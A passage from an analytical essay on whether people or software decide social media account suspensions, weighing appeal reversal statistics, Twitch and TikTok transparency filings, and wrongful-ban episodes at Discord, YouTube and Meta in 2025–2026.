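The gap is even wider for suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the period to August 2025, reports that more than 90% of suspensions were overturned, many by default. In the following report, the Centre overturned only 35% of the suspensions for which it had seen the content. Most of the earlier reversals showed only that platforms had supplied no material, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that platforms had become more careful.

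The 35% figure is also limited, because it is based only on cases in which platforms supplied evidence, and there were fewer than 150 of them. Users had sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions since June 2025, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. The Centre does not ask for content in the other cases, so platforms supplied evidence in just under 3% of eligible cases. MyJoyOnline reports that Meta provided evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 cases involving Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

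Platforms decide which files to send, so the reviewed cases may be the ones they could most easily defend. If so, the true error rate among disputed suspensions would be higher than 35%. But platforms may also have found content most easily when a single post led to the suspension, and it isn't clear whether those suspensions are more or less likely to be mistakes.

Platforms have given several explanations for not sending content. Some said they could not find it, even though users had supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms had agreed were enough. Some sent the text of the user's profile, which was little help. YouTube told Courthouse News (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025) that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. That concern is reasonable in principle, and YouTube later sent its first pieces of content.

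Some suspensions may also have no offending post to send. Most suspended users in the Centre's cases had allegedly broken rules about accounts rather than posts. LegumeAbi's suspension for evasion was of this kind. Missing content is therefore weak evidence that a suspension was wrong, and it doesn't show that nobody reviewed the case.

The Centre's results for deleted posts are a slightly closer comparison to jokes in chat. It overturned 17 of the 40 removals for harassment and bullying that it could review (43%), and 35 of the 77 for hate speech (45%). These rates suggest that such removals are often debatable. But they cover only individual posts that users cared enough about to dispute, and the harassment rate is based on very few cases.

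More recent numbers are higher. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the Centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and disagreed with platforms in 74% of the cases it could review. That figure includes complaints that a platform had left harmful content up, which is the opposite error from suspending an innocent user. According to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*, the Centre found that the content broke the platform's rules in 86% of about 1,000 cases involving possible scams.

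Suspensions remained the hardest cases to review. The Centre decided about 10,000 of its 16,800 cases that year in the user's favour because the platform had not sent the content, and most of those cases concerned suspensions. The Centre noticed some improvement at Meta. In one case, it disagreed with the closure of an Instagram account for counterfeiting, as the account seemed to belong to a real Italian shop selling genuine goods.

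Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the account will be restored. The Centre says it often can't tell whether platforms carry out its decisions. TikTok did restore a Romanian user's account, and removed the violation from its record, after the Centre found that the video behind the suspension was not hate speech. But someone who wins by default may still be locked out, even though their case would count as a successful appeal in the statistics.

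None of these figures is a reversal rate for Twitch. Twitch's March 2026 filing does not include one, but it covers disinformation, and the only account penalty it reports is one indefinite suspension for spreading misinformation in 2025.

### How a 30% reversal rate can mean 3% or 93%

Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts. The holders of 1,000 appeal, and the platform reverses 300 of those suspensions. The reversal rate is 30%.

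If the platform decided every appeal correctly, the 300 suspensions it reversed were wrong and the 700 it upheld were right. The other 9,000 people never appealed. The number of wrong suspensions could therefore be anywhere from 300 of the 10,000 (3%), if all of those people deserved their suspensions, to 9,300 (93%), if none of them did.

| Unappealed suspensions that were wrong | Wrong suspensions in total | Share of all 10,000 |
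|---|---:|---:|
| None of 9,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 5% (450) | 750 | 7.5% |
| 30% (2,700) | 3,000 | 30% |
| All 9,000 | 9,300 | 93% |

The error rate matches the reversal rate only in the third row, where unappealed suspensions were wrong as often as appealed ones. That would be a coincidence, because people don't decide at random whether to appeal. Spammers who lose a disposable account usually open another, and many people who know they broke a rule don't bother to appeal, which pulls the true error rate below 30%. But the rate is pushed up if innocent viewers wait out a 24-hour suspension or give up when they can't find the right form, and if rule-breakers appeal because they have a valuable channel to lose.

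I would guess that the true error rate on most services is well below the reversal rate, because so many suspended accounts are spam or bots. This guess is based on who tends to appeal, not on any count. I am less sure of it for chat suspensions alone, since those can also affect regular viewers.

Appeal outcomes are also an imperfect measure of mistaken suspensions. If Twitch reverses some suspensions out of mercy, fewer than 300 were mistakes. If it refuses some appeals automatically, as LegumeAbi suspects, some of the 700 refusals were mistakes too. The figures can rule out an error rate only if we assume that Twitch judged every appeal correctly.

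Reviewers also judge a decision by the platform's rules, which may be harsh. Under Twitch's rule on age, for example, upholding a suspension for an "I am 12" joke would count as correct. Many people who complain about losing an account over a joke object to this kind of result, and a reversal rate would not reflect their objection.

### Why a reversal doesn't identify who made the first decision

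A reversal shows that a later decision differed from an earlier one. Hurried staff can misread a joke as easily as software can. The second reviewer may also have had information that the first lacked, such as a streamer's assurance that the remark was welcome. Publicity can also prompt a second review, as it seems to have done for Swifty.

A reversal is evidence that software made the suspension only if the platform reverses software's suspensions more often than those made by staff. Suppose software makes half of the suspensions that users appeal, and the platform reverses 40% of those but only 20% of the ones made by staff. Out of 1,000 appeals, the platform would reverse 200 suspensions made by software and 100 made by staff, so a reversed suspension would have a two-in-three chance of having come from software. If the platform reversed both kinds at the same rate, the chance would be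 one in two, the same as for any appealed suspension.

The reverse is also possible. A company might let software act alone only in the clearest cases, such as floods of identical spam, and leave ambiguous jokes to its staff. The staff would then make the decisions most likely to be overturned, so a reversal would more likely reflect a human error than a software error.

The speed of a reversal, like its outcome, is a poor guide to whether a person or a program made the decision. DrLupo returned quickly and Skumnut slowly, but a person or a program could have made the decision in either case. A notice that meets the requirements of Article 17 would be more informative, provided it is worded more precisely than MOTHERv3's, which mentioned a "review" without explaining it.

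## What platforms say and publish about human review

Twitch says that people decide its suspensions and that its staff answer most reports within minutes. Both statements can be true even if nobody reads a joke in context, because "human review" can mean several things.

### Four kinds of human review

| Kind of review | What a person does | What it offers someone whose joke was flagged |
|---|---|---|
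| Review in context | Reads the message and the conversation around it before any penalty | Can prevent the suspension, if the rule makes allowances for jokes |
| One-line review | Reads only the flagged message before any penalty | Catches obvious software errors, but easily misses a joke |
| Review on appeal | Looks at the case once the account holder contests it | Can end the suspension, but only after the account holder has lost access |
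| Sample checks | Examines some past decisions to see how many were wrong | Usually nothing, unless the sample happens to include their case |

A company that does only one-line review can truthfully say that a person approved every suspension, but this kind of review protects account holders much less than review in context. Even the experienced viewers in the study by Moon and colleagues often struggled to judge a comment without the preceding chat.

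### What Twitch's chief executive said

Dan Clancy gave Twitch's clearest public answer about AI bans on 23 December 2023, when Roflgator complained to him about suspensions over jokes. Sportskeeda quotes him as saying, "we don't have AI banning anyone." He said Twitch used AI for AutoMod but that AutoMod had nothing to do with bans, which fits Twitch's developer documentation.

Clancy blamed the mistakes on people. He said humans are sometimes "quite bad at detecting when something is a joke", and suggested that AI might do better.

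Clancy's answer deserves some weight because he ran Twitch and should have known how it suspended accounts, and blaming his own staff did not flatter the company. But he also had an interest in calming a worried audience, and he offered no figures that an outsider could check. Some Reddit users did not believe him. Another thought the answer made things "kinda worse" because it meant that Twitch's staff were ignoring context. This second objection is stronger because it applies even if his answer was accurate.

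He denied that AI bans people, but that doesn't rule out bans by other automatic systems, such as a simple list of forbidden phrases. He was also talking only about who imposes the ban, not how a message comes to that person's attention.

### How a person could approve every ban and still miss the joke

Suppose a streamer invites a threat, and someone in chat writes, "lose again and I'm coming over there to end you." A classifier labels the message a threat and adds it to a queue. A reviewer sees the message, the sender's name and the rule, has a few seconds to decide, and confirms the violation without learning that the streamer had invited it. A human has suspended the account, as Clancy said, but the software selected the message and suggested the offence.

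Twitch states in its March 2026 filing that its staff review what its detection models flag. These reviewers may have the whole chat log and plenty of time to read it, but this is unconfirmed.

The outcome in the earlier example of a million chat messages depends heavily on the reviewer. The classifier flagged 800 real violations and 999 harmless messages. The table assumes the reviewer confirms all the real violations and clears some share of the harmless messages.

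| Harmless messages the reviewer clears | Wrong penalties | Share of all penalties that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 999 | 56% |
| Half | about 500 | 38% |
| 90% | about 100 | 11% |
| 99% | about 10 | 1% |

In every row, a person looked at every case before the penalty. An outsider can therefore learn very little about the error rate from the statement that people make the decisions. To estimate the rate, they would need to know how often the reviewers disagree with the software, and how often the reviewers are right when they do.

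### Answering most reports in ten minutes

Twitch reported in its filing that it answered 85% of user reports in under ten minutes in 2025, and 96% in under an hour. The 2024 figures were slightly lower, at 82.6% and 93.4%, according to Twitch's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for that year.

Most reports received no more than ten minutes of attention, since that time also includes any wait in the queue. Ten minutes would still be enough to check the context usefully. A reviewer could read the 20 messages before a joke in well under a minute. Reading everything from the previous two minutes would be harder in a very busy channel. At the average pace of the channels that Moon and colleagues studied, it would take more than ten minutes at one second per message.

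The figures set no lower limit, and they might even include responses from a program that closed duplicate reports.

A fast response from Twitch is also weak evidence of automation. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of moderation on very large platforms, found that automation was associated with faster enforcement, while manual moderation often took longer. But Twitch's reviewers work around the clock and have good reason to act quickly on a live service.

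Twitch also says it uses "extensive human review" to help keep its penalties accurate and fair. The phrase could refer to any of the four kinds of review, and it does not mean that every penalty is reviewed. Twitch described its review of Jill Bearup's almost empty account as "extensive" too, which is a reason to treat the word with caution.

Twitch gives the same assurance in answer to the code's question about how platforms protect their reporting systems from "mass-flagging", or mass reporting. Human review is a sensible defence against this, provided the reviewer judges the remark itself.

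The filing also confirms that software checks chat messages across the whole service before anyone else sees them. A feature called Nudges detects potentially harmful messages and prompts users to reconsider before sending them. Twitch extended Nudges from desktop to its phone apps in 2025. Nudges is the closest match in Twitch's own documents to the unseen system that Cragsand described, but it only prompts users, and Twitch does not describe it as a source of suspensions.

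### Accounts that Twitch penalises in bulk

Most of the account penalties in the filing are for fake accounts and networks of bots. Twitch reports an average of 7,551,279 of these penalties a month in 2025, or about 248,000 a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 4,100 hours a day, or over 500 people working eight-hour shifts.

Twitch writes that its moderation team verifies such violations and then issues the penalty, which suggests a person is involved. But it also writes that it takes "mass action" to remove suspicious accounts linked by their metadata. One employee could approve a list of thousands of accounts without opening any of them. That would be human review only in a loose sense, and less thorough than even one-line review.

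This makes it hard to apply Clancy's statement to every account on Twitch. He may have meant only people suspended for what they said, as in Roflgator's complaint. He may also not have counted these systems as AI, although Twitch's filing lists a machine-learning model among its tools for catching streamers who inflate their audience figures.

Mass action on linked accounts also fits what happened to LegumeAbi, whose two accounts were closed two seconds apart. The match is close but not exact, because Twitch describes using it against people who evade suspensions for botting or spam, and LegumeAbi's first suspension was for fraud.

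Penalties for fake accounts more than tripled from a 2024 average of 2,353,057 a month, and penalties for hijacked accounts or impersonation rose from 61 a month to 157,956. Twitch attributes the higher volumes mainly to better detection and more proactive measures against spam and fraud. The second increase is so large that it probably also reflects a change in what Twitch counts.

Twitch issues so many penalties that even a very accurate system would affect a fair number of innocent people. If one in 10,000 of the accounts it penalised as fake were genuine, Twitch would wrongly penalise about 9,000 accounts a year. It publishes no error rate alongside these figures. In doubtful cases, Twitch says it may instead ask the owner of a suspected bot account to verify a phone number, or automatically report the account to its staff for review, depending on the software's confidence level.

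### Could people read every report of hate speech?

Twitch's figures on hate speech are more relevant to the complaints about chat. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* (2026) summarises the company's report for 2025, which covers chat messages as well as streams, recorded videos and profiles.

| Twitch's hate speech figures for 2025 | Number |
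|---|---:|
| Notices received | 470,558 |
| Actions under Twitch's own rules | 45,368 |
| Actions under the law | 36 |
| Further cases on Twitch's own initiative | 1,662 |

The summary does not specify whether these figures are worldwide or European. Twitch filed the report under an EU code, which suggests they are European, but the summary describes content across the whole platform.

The notices average about 1,290 a day. If each takes a minute to read, that is around 21 hours of work, which three people on eight-hour shifts could do. If each takes ten minutes, Twitch would need about 27 people a day. If the figures cover only the EU and the worldwide total is five times as high, reading each notice for a minute would take about 13 people. Any of these staffing levels is realistic for a service of Twitch's size.

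Besides hate speech, reviewers have to deal with reports of threats, bullying, sexual remarks and much else. If hate speech made up a tenth of all reports, spending a minute on every report would again take about 27 people. Reports also arrive unevenly, since a single raid on a popular channel can produce many at once.

Reading all 57 billion chat messages sent on Twitch in 2020 would have taken around 43,000 hours a day, even at one second per message. Twitch can have people read what users report, but it has to rely on software to check the rest.

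The calculation shows that Twitch could have people read the reports, so a lack of staff is not a good reason to doubt Clancy. But it doesn't support him much either, because it doesn't show that people actually read the reports, let alone the surrounding chat.

Twitch took roughly one action for every ten notices. Some notices must have been about the same remark, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a single report does not usually lead to a penalty. This is evidence against the simplest version of the mass-reporting theory, in which a bot suspends anyone who is reported. However, a system that acts only after many reports about one person could produce the same ratio.

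Only about 3.5% of the cases in which Twitch acted began on its own initiative. That share would probably be higher if hidden software were suspending many people for hateful messages. But Twitch's software can file its own reports, as it does for suspected bots, and some of those may be counted among the notices. The figures also leave out the other subjects Cragsand listed, such as threats.

According to the summary, enforcement combines automated detection with review by a team that covers 23 languages, and the median review time was under an hour. Nobody outside Twitch appears to have tested these claims under the code. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes the company reports as self-assessments. Seven of the code's twelve signatories face a yearly independent audit of their commitments because they are very large platforms,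 but Twitch is not one of them. In late 2025, outside organisations sent test notices to see how quickly platforms would review them. Twitch had agreed to take part but received none.

### Who the reviewers are

According to Strawhun, Twitch said in its report for 2020 that in-house moderators reviewed reports from users and detection software, then issued penalties. Twitch also described the vast majority of its content as ephemeral. If nobody kept a recording, a reviewer can't use the streamer's reaction to judge whether a comment was a joke.

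BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on sustainability and human rights, worked with Twitch and Amazon between December 2021 and May 2022 to assess Twitch's procedures. It read internal documents and interviewed outside experts. BSR's *Twitch Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2023) is broadly favourable and describes the hiring, training and quality control of moderators as apparently designed to respect users' rights. BSR states that the assessment is not an audit and relied partly on information from Twitch.

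BSR gives the most specific account of how software and people divided the work. For live video, Twitch used machine learning only to flag possible nudity or violence in screenshots. The software made many errors, so people had to review every flagged video before Twitch imposed a penalty. BSR does not describe an equivalent arrangement for chat text.

BSR also advised Twitch to prepare for times when "extensive human reviewer involvement" might not always be possible for everything that users report or software flags. This suggests that people were still closely involved in those cases in 2022. A growing service gets more reports in more languages, and BSR expected Twitch to rely more heavily on automated tools as it grew.

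BSR thought Twitch would need both employed and outsourced moderators as it expanded. Contractors may misread jokes if they don't speak the dialect or know the community. BSR said outsourced moderation has known problems with dialect skills and with sending content to reviewers who are fluent in the language. BSR also recommended better training, including on how to apply Twitch's rules across cultures.

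The assessment is more than four years old. It ended in the year Twitch bought Spirit AI, so it doesn't cover what Twitch later did with that company's software. The March 2026 filing is more recent but less detailed. In answering the code's question about teams, Twitch lists departments such as Trust & Safety and Community Health, but doesn't say how many reviewers they employ or how many cases each reviewer handles in a shift.

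### TikTok is more open about automation

A count of suspensions that software decided alone would be more useful than any of the Twitch figures above. TikTok, whose LIVE service competes with Twitch, comes closer to publishing such a count in its Digital Services Act reports.

TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of rule-breaking content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to a summary by Global Dating Insights, a trade publication. The content counted includes videos, advertisements, product listings, live streams and, for the first time, comments.

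A figure for live streams alone would be a better comparison. TikTok said in its *Digital Services Act* (2025) announcement that its report for the first half of 2025 had added figures on automated LIVE enforcement, but the announcement does not include them. It reports 27.8 million removals and an accuracy rate of 99.2% across all types of content.

The later checks on TikTok's decisions are sample checks, or something close to them. They are useful because they can reveal an error rate, which Clancy's assurance can't. But they come after the penalty, and they help a user only if TikTok corrects the mistakes it finds. The percentages also cover content rather than accounts. Losing an account is much more serious than having a comment removed, and TikTok may well involve people more often before it closes an account.

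### How far to trust the official figures

In 2026 the EU's largest platforms published their first transparency reports in a common format, which the European Commission introduced to make the reports easier to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks eight social networks' reports for the second half of 2025 against the Commission's public database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. The eight networks do not include Twitch.

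The platforms' reports and the database should describe the same decisions, but often they don't. TikTok reported 258.69 million actions taken on its own initiative, while the database contains 169.18 million. The difference of almost 90 million is far larger than any estimate of mistakes based on TikTok's error rate. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions against user content, while the database contains only 0.17 million.

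Platforms also describe human involvement inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their decisions in the database fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions there partly automated, but its report gave very high levels of fully automated moderation. X labelled almost all its decisions manual, even though it had acted almost instantly. If Twitch labelled a suspension partly automated, the label would not show whether a person had read the chat or only pressed a button. A penalty issued too soon after a message for anyone to have read it would be better evidence that no person reviewed the case.

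TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated, close to the 93.8% it announced. But Trujillo and colleagues found 36 days on which TikTok submitted nothing, and a typical delay of more than two weeks.

Accuracy rates need even more careful interpretation, because software can be highly accurate yet miss many violations if nearly everything it examines is acceptable. Facebook reported accuracy that rounded to 100% but recall of only 52%, meaning its software missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported 99% accuracy for user content, with recall of 0.15%.

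The 97.6% that later checks confirmed at TikTok appears to be the precision in its official report, which also gives an accuracy of 91.8% and a recall of 93.8%. If all three figures came from one sample, about 96% of the items in it must have broken the rules. Far fewer ordinary comments do, so these figures can't show how often TikTok's software would flag a harmless one. Precision does show how often its penalties were right, provided the checks were sound. An error rate of 2.4% would mean roughly 3.7 million mistakes among the automated decisions in the database for those six months.

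### Software that listens to streams for advertisers

In September 2026, Clancy said on a podcast that Twitch transcribes streams and uses AI to judge whether a streamer suits a particular brand (Grayson, 2026, *Twitch Is Using AI To Decide Which Streamers Can Make Money*). Twitch also looks for moments during a broadcast that an advertiser might not want to appear beside.

A streamer whom this system rates as unsuitable may lose advertising but can still stream and chat, so it doesn't contradict what Clancy said about bans. The lost income can still matter to people who live from streaming. JP "itmeJP" McDaniel, a longtime streamer, wondered whether the system explained a fall in his advertising revenue. The VTuber LuminusRed feared that the AI would remove ads from her streams because she is a lesbian, and said she had already earned less when she used tags such as "lesbian". Neither streamer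 has shown that the new system reduced their income, but LuminusRed's worry is reasonable, given the bias that Hartmann and colleagues found in other companies' filters.

The transcripts might also help with jokes in chat. BSR worried in 2022 that live content is gone the moment it is broadcast, but Twitch now transcribes what streamers say. A transcript might not capture a streamer's laugh, but it would have recorded Megawastaken explaining Skumnut's joke to his audience. A reviewer could find such an explanation in seconds if Twitch gives the transcripts to the people who decide on suspensions. On the podcast, Clancy was answering a question about advertising and described the transcripts only as a tool for brands.

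## Disputed and admitted errors at YouTube, Discord and Meta

Outsiders can't check Twitch's statement that people decide its suspensions. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, made a similar claim in July 2026 while apologising for more than 8,000 wrongful bans and explaining how they had happened. YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced complaints about automated bans in 2025 but admitted much less.

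### Discord's reviewers cleared accounts that stayed banned

In early July 2026, Discord users complained of bans over pictures of chessboards, game textures and other harmless things. One said Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot, as Dellinger reported in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026).

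Discord replied in a series of posts on X. In the first, it mentioned only about 200 accounts that its systems had wrongly banned over one weekend, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). Later in the series, it said they had wrongly banned about 8,200 more since May.

Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, linked only the weekend's 200 bans to grid-like images and attributed the rest to "other benign images", though many news outlets blamed grids for all of these bans in their headlines. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes him and the company at length.

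Discord wrote that its systems compare uploads with known harmful material and that this can produce false positives. It said a member of staff therefore "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". In the same thread, it described a bug that had caused action to be taken before the review.

| Step | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches an upload to known harmful material | The user can't upload anything for a while | Discord banned the account |
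| A member of staff checks the image | Before any ban | After the ban |
| The member of staff finds it harmless | The user can upload again | The ban stayed in place |

By Discord's account, reviewers examined these cases and overruled the software, but their decisions had no effect. The OECD's machine-written summary, *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), reports that the flagged images bypassed human review, which doesn't match Discord's description. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* expresses doubt that a reviewer would decide a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban, and apparently none did.

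Discord's claim that review always comes before action was therefore untrue for more than 8,000 accounts. The claim is imprecise even when the system works, because Discord stops a user's uploads before the review, and that is an action. The pause is still a sensible design because, like an AutoMod hold, it does little harm to an innocent user and a person can end it.

The episode is also good evidence that human review catches errors, since staff rejected the software's flags thousands of times. Calculating how often the software was wrong would require Discord to publish how many flags its reviewers confirmed.

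Someone had looked at the cases of many Discord users who were wrongly banned for weeks, though the length of the bans could reasonably have led those users to think otherwise.

### Two months without anyone noticing

Discord wrongly banned an average of about 130 accounts a day until the first weekend of July if the bug began on 1 May, or about 240 a day if it began at the end of May. It banned only about 100 a day during the weekend that drew attention, so the bans had not suddenly become more frequent. But the people affected now had something in common. They could compare notes, see that they had all posted grids, and make a complaint that others could easily understand.

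People who lose accounts over chat jokes have no such obvious pattern to point to, because each joke is different, so a fault that affected them could go unnoticed for longer.

It is more surprising that Discord did not notice. Its own staff had cleared these accounts, so a daily count of cleared accounts that were still banned would have exposed the bug within a day or two. Discord admitted that it should have found the problem sooner and promised better safeguards.

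Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central, so the 8,400 bans affected about one in 24,000. A fault that affected the same share of Twitch's 105 million monthly users would close about 4,400 accounts, hundreds of times the number of Twitch cases reported in the press.

Discord says it has restored every affected account. X users disputed this in a community note, a correction that users can attach to a post, according to Windows Central. Some people still locked out may have lost their accounts for other reasons.

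### How a chessboard can match an illegal image

The software in this case compared images, whereas the classifiers described earlier score chat. Discord said only that the software used "similarity matching". One common method is perceptual hashing, which PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) explains with help from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. A program turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into squares, then gives each square a value based on its brightness compared with its neighbours. Together these values make a fingerprint, which the program can check against those of known illegal images.

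If the program matched only identical fingerprints, someone could evade it by altering an image enough to change a few values, so it has to allow some difference. Allowing more difference makes the program flag more innocent pictures, just as lowering a classifier's threshold does.

A chessboard consists almost entirely of squares lighter or darker than their neighbours, so it might easily come too close to something on the list. *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026) reports that users had another theory. They suspected that people had been hiding illegal pictures behind grids, and that this had made Discord's software too sensitive to grids. Discord's posts don't establish which explanation is correct.

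A given picture always produces the same fingerprint, so these mistakes repeat. If a Minecraft screenshot matches by mistake, it will presumably match again for everyone who posts it.

Dellinger noticed that Discord and Vishnevskiy seemed to avoid the word "AI", although most of the angry users said it and Discord has written elsewhere about using machine learning to find abuse images. A program that compares fingerprints arguably isn't AI, so Discord could perhaps have said truthfully, as Clancy did of Twitch, that no AI was banning anyone, even while an automatic system was closing thousands of accounts.

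### YouTube's terminations of November 2025

YouTube says on its help pages that software acts without human review only when it is highly confident of a violation, and that trained reviewers evaluate the other cases. The automated original decisions that creators protested in November 2025 were therefore something YouTube openly allows. The sharper dispute was over appeals, which YouTube said were reviewed by people.

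The best-known case involved Enderman, a technology creator with a nine-year-old channel and more than 380,000 subscribers. He believed that YouTube's software had wrongly linked his channel to someone else's and that no person had checked. In the notice he shared, YouTube said only that his channel "wasn't following our policy on Terms of Service", according to Sportskeeda's *YouTube falsely terminating creators' channels controversy*. His posts about it spread quickly, and YouTube later restored the channel (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

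A false link is dangerous because YouTube bars the owner of a terminated channel from using or creating any other. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that YouTube uses both software and people to find and close related channels. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* points out that it isn't clear how YouTube decides two channels are related. Because YouTube's supposed objection was to who owned Enderman's channel, a reviewer would have needed to see and assess the evidence for the link, and watching the videos would not have helped much.

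Other creators said that YouTube had refused their appeals within minutes. The animator Nani Josh lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers on 13 November for "spam and scam", although he said every video was original. YouTube rejected his appeal in five minutes, according to PPC Land. A reviewer could not watch much of a large channel in that time. They could have read the notes from the first decision and agreed with them, but that is a weak safeguard if the notes were wrong.

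YouTube's support staff also gave one creator contradictory answers. On 11 November they said that the channel was back and that its videos would return within a day or two. Hours later they wrote that it would "remain terminated" because the team had "checked this again". PPC Land reports that YouTube described such second decisions as human reviews. Two reviewers may have disagreed about this channel, or support staff may have sent the first message too early, in which case a personal reply from them does not prove that a review has finished.

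PiunikaWeb also reported that YouTube had admitted using AI to help process appeals. This is consistent with the claim that people review them, since the software might only sort the queue or summarise a case. But the reviewer might simply confirm the program's decision.

### A few reversals among hundreds of complaints

On 13 November YouTube said its staff had spent a week re-reviewing hundreds of cases that people had raised on social media. They upheld the vast majority and reversed only "a handful", according to PPC Land, and found no bugs. Some of the terminations they upheld were for uploading huge numbers of low-value videos, copying other people's work with few changes, or luring viewers to outside websites.

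If YouTube judged these cases well, only a few per cent of the complaints were justified, so a surge in complaints may not mean a surge in errors. Some people who have broken the rules complain loudly, and others may not realise they have broken them.

But YouTube was reviewing its own decisions, under rules that are open to interpretation, such as the one against mass uploading for the sole purpose of gaining views. When the independent Appeals Centre Europe could see the content behind a suspension, it disagreed with the platform 35% of the time. Its cases were different and came from several services, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that YouTube's own recheck can't be treated as conclusive.

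The recheck also came too early to help Nani Josh much, since he lost his channel on the day YouTube published the results. YouTube's statement that it had found no bug is only as reliable as its methods for finding bugs. Discord might have sincerely said in June 2026 that it had found no bug, even though it had already wrongly banned thousands of people.

YouTube gave no exact count of the channels it restored. It restored Enderman's channel, and Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* reports that others came back after posts about them went viral on X.

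The number of channels known to have been restored is tiny compared with the 12 million that YouTube reported terminating in 2025, most of which were probably spam. According to Creator Handbook, YouTube did not provide data on how many channels it reinstated after review. If YouTube was wrong about only one termination in 1,000, it closed 12,000 channels by mistake.

YouTube said in October 2025 that it upholds the majority of terminations on appeal, which could mean anything from 51% to 99%. In the same post, it said that reviewers also consider whether the company has since dropped the rule in question, so some successful appeals may reflect a rule change rather than a mistake. YouTube also began letting some creators apply for a new channel a year after losing the old one. These channels start with no subscribers, so they shouldn't count as restorations.

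The press described Enderman as a technology creator and Nani Josh as an animator, and neither as a live streamer. The one clear streamer case from this period had a milder outcome. In December 2025, YouTube restricted one of a streamer's videos after software apparently mistook his laugh for graphic content, as Gwilliam reported in *YouTube AI restricts streamer’s video after mistaking a laugh for “graphic content”* (2025). The streamer lost the video's advertising income but kept his channel.

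### Meta's partial answer

Instagram users complained of mass bans in June 2025 and blamed AI. Later that month, Facebook group administrators made a similar complaint about their groups. Meta said it was fixing the problem with groups, according to the headline of a TechCrunch report that Dellinger links to. Meta thus admitted that something had gone wrong, but not that software had made the decisions. The admission also concerned groups, and a person can lose a Facebook group but keep their account.

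楊 writes that Meta never publicly confirmed whether AI was to blame, and that by July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, was calling for more transparency. Neither Dellinger nor 楊 says how many accounts were affected. Meta's official reports are inconsistent about automation, so they don't show whether a person or an automated system made the decisions.

The Meta complaints are therefore the weakest evidence of the three. They show that many people believed software had banned them unfairly, as Cragsand believed about Twitch.

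### How far these cases apply to jokes on Twitch

Discord's software compared images, and YouTube's searched for spam or for channels with the same owner. None of the software in these cases assessed live chat messages. A company also has a much stronger reason to act before human review when it suspects child abuse material than when someone has made a crude joke to a friend.

Review is also easier in some of these cases. A reviewer can quickly see that a chessboard is harmless without knowing who posted it or why, but needs to know what the streamer has been doing that week to tell whether "I will kick you to death" is a joke. Discord's reviewers were apparently good at correcting their software, but that doesn't mean Twitch's reviewers would be equally good at recognising jokes.

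We can learn little about chat moderation from the mistakes in matching images, but Discord's review failure could occur on any service. Software normally updates an account's status after a reviewer's decision, so a bug like Discord's would keep a Twitch viewer locked out even if a reviewer had read the whole conversation, understood the joke and cleared the viewer. None of the reported Twitch cases shows that this has happened there. But if it had, some account owners would have seen much the same thing they reported, such as Twitch eventually restoring their accounts without an explanation.
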